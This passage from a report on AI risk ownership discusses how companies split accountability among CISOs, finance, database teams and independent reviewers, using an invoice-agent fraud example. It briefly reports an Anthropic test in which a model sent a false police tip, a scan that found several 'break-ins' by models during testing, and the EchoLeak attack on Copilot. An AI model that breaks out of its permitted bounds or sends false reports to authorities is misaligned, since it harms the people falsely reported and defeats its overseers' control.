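TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (9 October 2026) warns that when companies don't decide who owns AI risk, CISOs could take the blame for incidents they can't prevent. The experts it cites want CISOs' authority to match their accountability.

Erwin (2026) argues in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* that CISOs must answer for their own decisions and programmes, but not for every decision that contributes to an incident. Erwin draws on experience as CISO of Fastly, which sells internet infrastructure and security services. One team may run the vulnerable software, another the affected servers, and a third may carry out the response. Yet in Fastly's survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach.

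Two American cases have made security chiefs nervous, although both involved accusations of hiding or misstating security problems, not simply failing to stop an attack. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after a data breach. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the Commission dropped the rest in November 2025. These cases suggest that a CISO who reports a risk honestly has less to fear from the courts than one who hides it, though an honest CISO can still be fired.

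In Fastly's survey, 94% of organisations were changing their policies on CISO liability. Some changes involve boards more closely or define roles better, while others provide legal support. Erwin thinks both kinds of change have a place, but points out that legal support doesn't fix security vulnerabilities.

A company can match the CISO's authority to their accountability by giving them more power or by holding them accountable for less. For the invoice agent, the CISO could reasonably have the power to refuse a launch and to suspend the agent in an emergency. But it would be unreasonable to let the CISO set payment limits or decide which staff may edit supplier records, because the CISO would then be running part of the finance department. The company therefore has to rely mostly on the second approach and hold other people accountable for the systems they control.

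Erwin advises boards to ask whether the organisation gave the CISO the means to deal with a risk and, if it delayed, who accepted that risk. If a thief changes a supplier's telephone number through the invoice agent, answers the verification call and collects €60,000, responsibility depends on what happened before the theft.

| Before the theft | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The threat model didn't mention telephone numbers | Whoever made the threat model |
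| The reviewer reported the problem, and the database team missed the agreed date for fixing it | Head of the database team |
| The head of finance read the report and chose to launch anyway | Head of finance |
| The reviewer asked for two days to test the control, and an executive refused | The executive |
| A later update removed the control, and nobody told the reviewer | Head of the database team |
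| The accounts team launched the agent without telling anyone | Head of accounts |

The CISO appears in this table only if their own team made the threat model. The company can tell these situations apart only if it has kept a dated record of what the reviewer reported, to whom, and what that person decided. Each acceptance of risk should have an end date. Otherwise, a head of finance who accepted a weakness for six weeks while the database team repaired it might find it still there two years later.

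Matching authority to accountability does more to make blame fair than to prevent harm. In the test that led to the false police tip, Anthropic had all the authority it needed, because it controlled the model, the instructions and the internet connection. But its instructions didn't cover forms, and the company took 72 days to notice. EchoLeak shows another limit. No customer could have given its CISO authority over Microsoft's software, so the CISO could only have advised against connecting Copilot to certain data, or asked somebody to accept the risk.

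If the CISO can refuse a launch that the head of finance wants, someone above both has to settle the dispute. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy and health, requires an organisation's management body to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures. Members of that body can be liable for breaches of the rules on those measures.

In *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture proposes a different solution in an interview with Alspach (2026). He wants every organisation to have one fully empowered executive who examines the risks of new AI systems daily and regularly discusses them with the board. The aim is to discuss risk at the same time as moving faster. This would help a company where nobody brings the two discussions together. But an AI risk officer would have no more control over the supplier database than the CISO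 does, and could easily become the next person blamed for it.

### The case for an independent reviewer

Even people with the right authority can overlook their own mistakes. Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, describes a company whose own security team set up an internal agent that could reach financial models, strategic documents and private communications. Thousands of employees could ask it for information they weren't entitled to see, according to ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*. Vintz doesn't name the company, and Tenable benefits from concern about such exposures, so the story is weak evidence of how common they are. But it does raise the question of who reviews an agent when the security team owns it.

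Banks have long used the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. Operators run the business and manage the risks it creates. A risk oversight function sets standards, gives advice and challenges the operators' decisions. Internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs, and report to the board so that no executive can silence them.

| Line | People in the invoice example | What they do |
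|---|---|---|
| Operators | Accounts team, developers and the teams that run the connected systems | Make the threat model, apply the controls and own the losses |
| Risk oversight | Security reviewers who didn't build the agent | Test the controls and approve or refuse the launch |
| Audit | Internal auditors | Check months later whether the reviews were sound and the controls still work |

Auditors shouldn't approve launches, because they would later have to judge their own decisions. Instead, they might pick 20 approved agents a year and check whether the person who accepted each risk had the authority to do so. For the invoice agent, they would also submit a bank account change to the supplier database and check whether the database still held it for approval.

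A security team can have two roles in this model. It acts as an operator when it runs the gateway or builds an agent to sort security alerts, and as risk oversight when it reviews other departments' agents. A large company can separate these roles, for example by having a technology risk team under the chief risk officer review whatever the security team builds. A smaller company could ask an engineer from another department or hire an outside tester to do the review.

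Independence is valuable only if the reviewer looks at the system itself. Suppose the accounts team misses 30% of dangerous paths and a reviewer, working separately, also misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss:

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If the reviewer reads only the accounts team's threat model, the figure will be much closer to 30%, because a path the team never thought of won't be in the document. Real figures will usually fall in between, since people in the same company tend to share assumptions.

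Anthropic's search for break-ins gives some support for involving outsiders. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing for an outside review exposed the gap because it made the staff collect their evidence again. This isn't evidence that outsiders are better investigators, since METR didn't find the missing incident itself.

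Official advice also favours independent review. The UK code recommends that developers and system operators use independent security testers with skills relevant to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems in which agents have powerful access. Bot Mutiny reports that, after the police tip, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Transluce would presumably be a candidate for such work.

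### What independence costs

A reviewer who comes to the agent fresh needs time to understand it, and the company loses the agent's savings while it waits. Suppose the invoice agent would save €1,000 per working day, an independent review delays it by ten working days, and the reviewer's time costs €5,000:

(€1,000 × 10 days) + €5,000 = €15,000

In the first design, the agent could lose €200,000 in a day. If that were the most it could lose, the €15,000 review would have to reduce the chance of such a loss by at least 7.5 percentage points (15,000 / 200,000) to pay for itself. If a fraud could continue unnoticed for 20 working days and cost €4 million, a reduction of about 0.4 points would be enough. For an agent that only searches public manuals and could cause at most €5,000 of damage, the review would cost more than it could save. These figures exclude harm to outsiders and leaked contracts,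 both of which strengthen the case for reviewing the invoice agent.

The company can shorten the delay by involving the reviewer while the developers are still designing the agent. But a reviewer who helped choose the controls will find it harder to admit that one of them doesn't work. It's safer for one security engineer to advise on the design and another to test the result, though a company with only two would then have both working on the same agent.

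Changes after launch add to the time spent on review. If every full review of a change took an extra ten days, teams would start describing their changes as minor. An independent reviewer could instead check changes to payments and bank details before they take effect, and look at a sample of the others afterwards.
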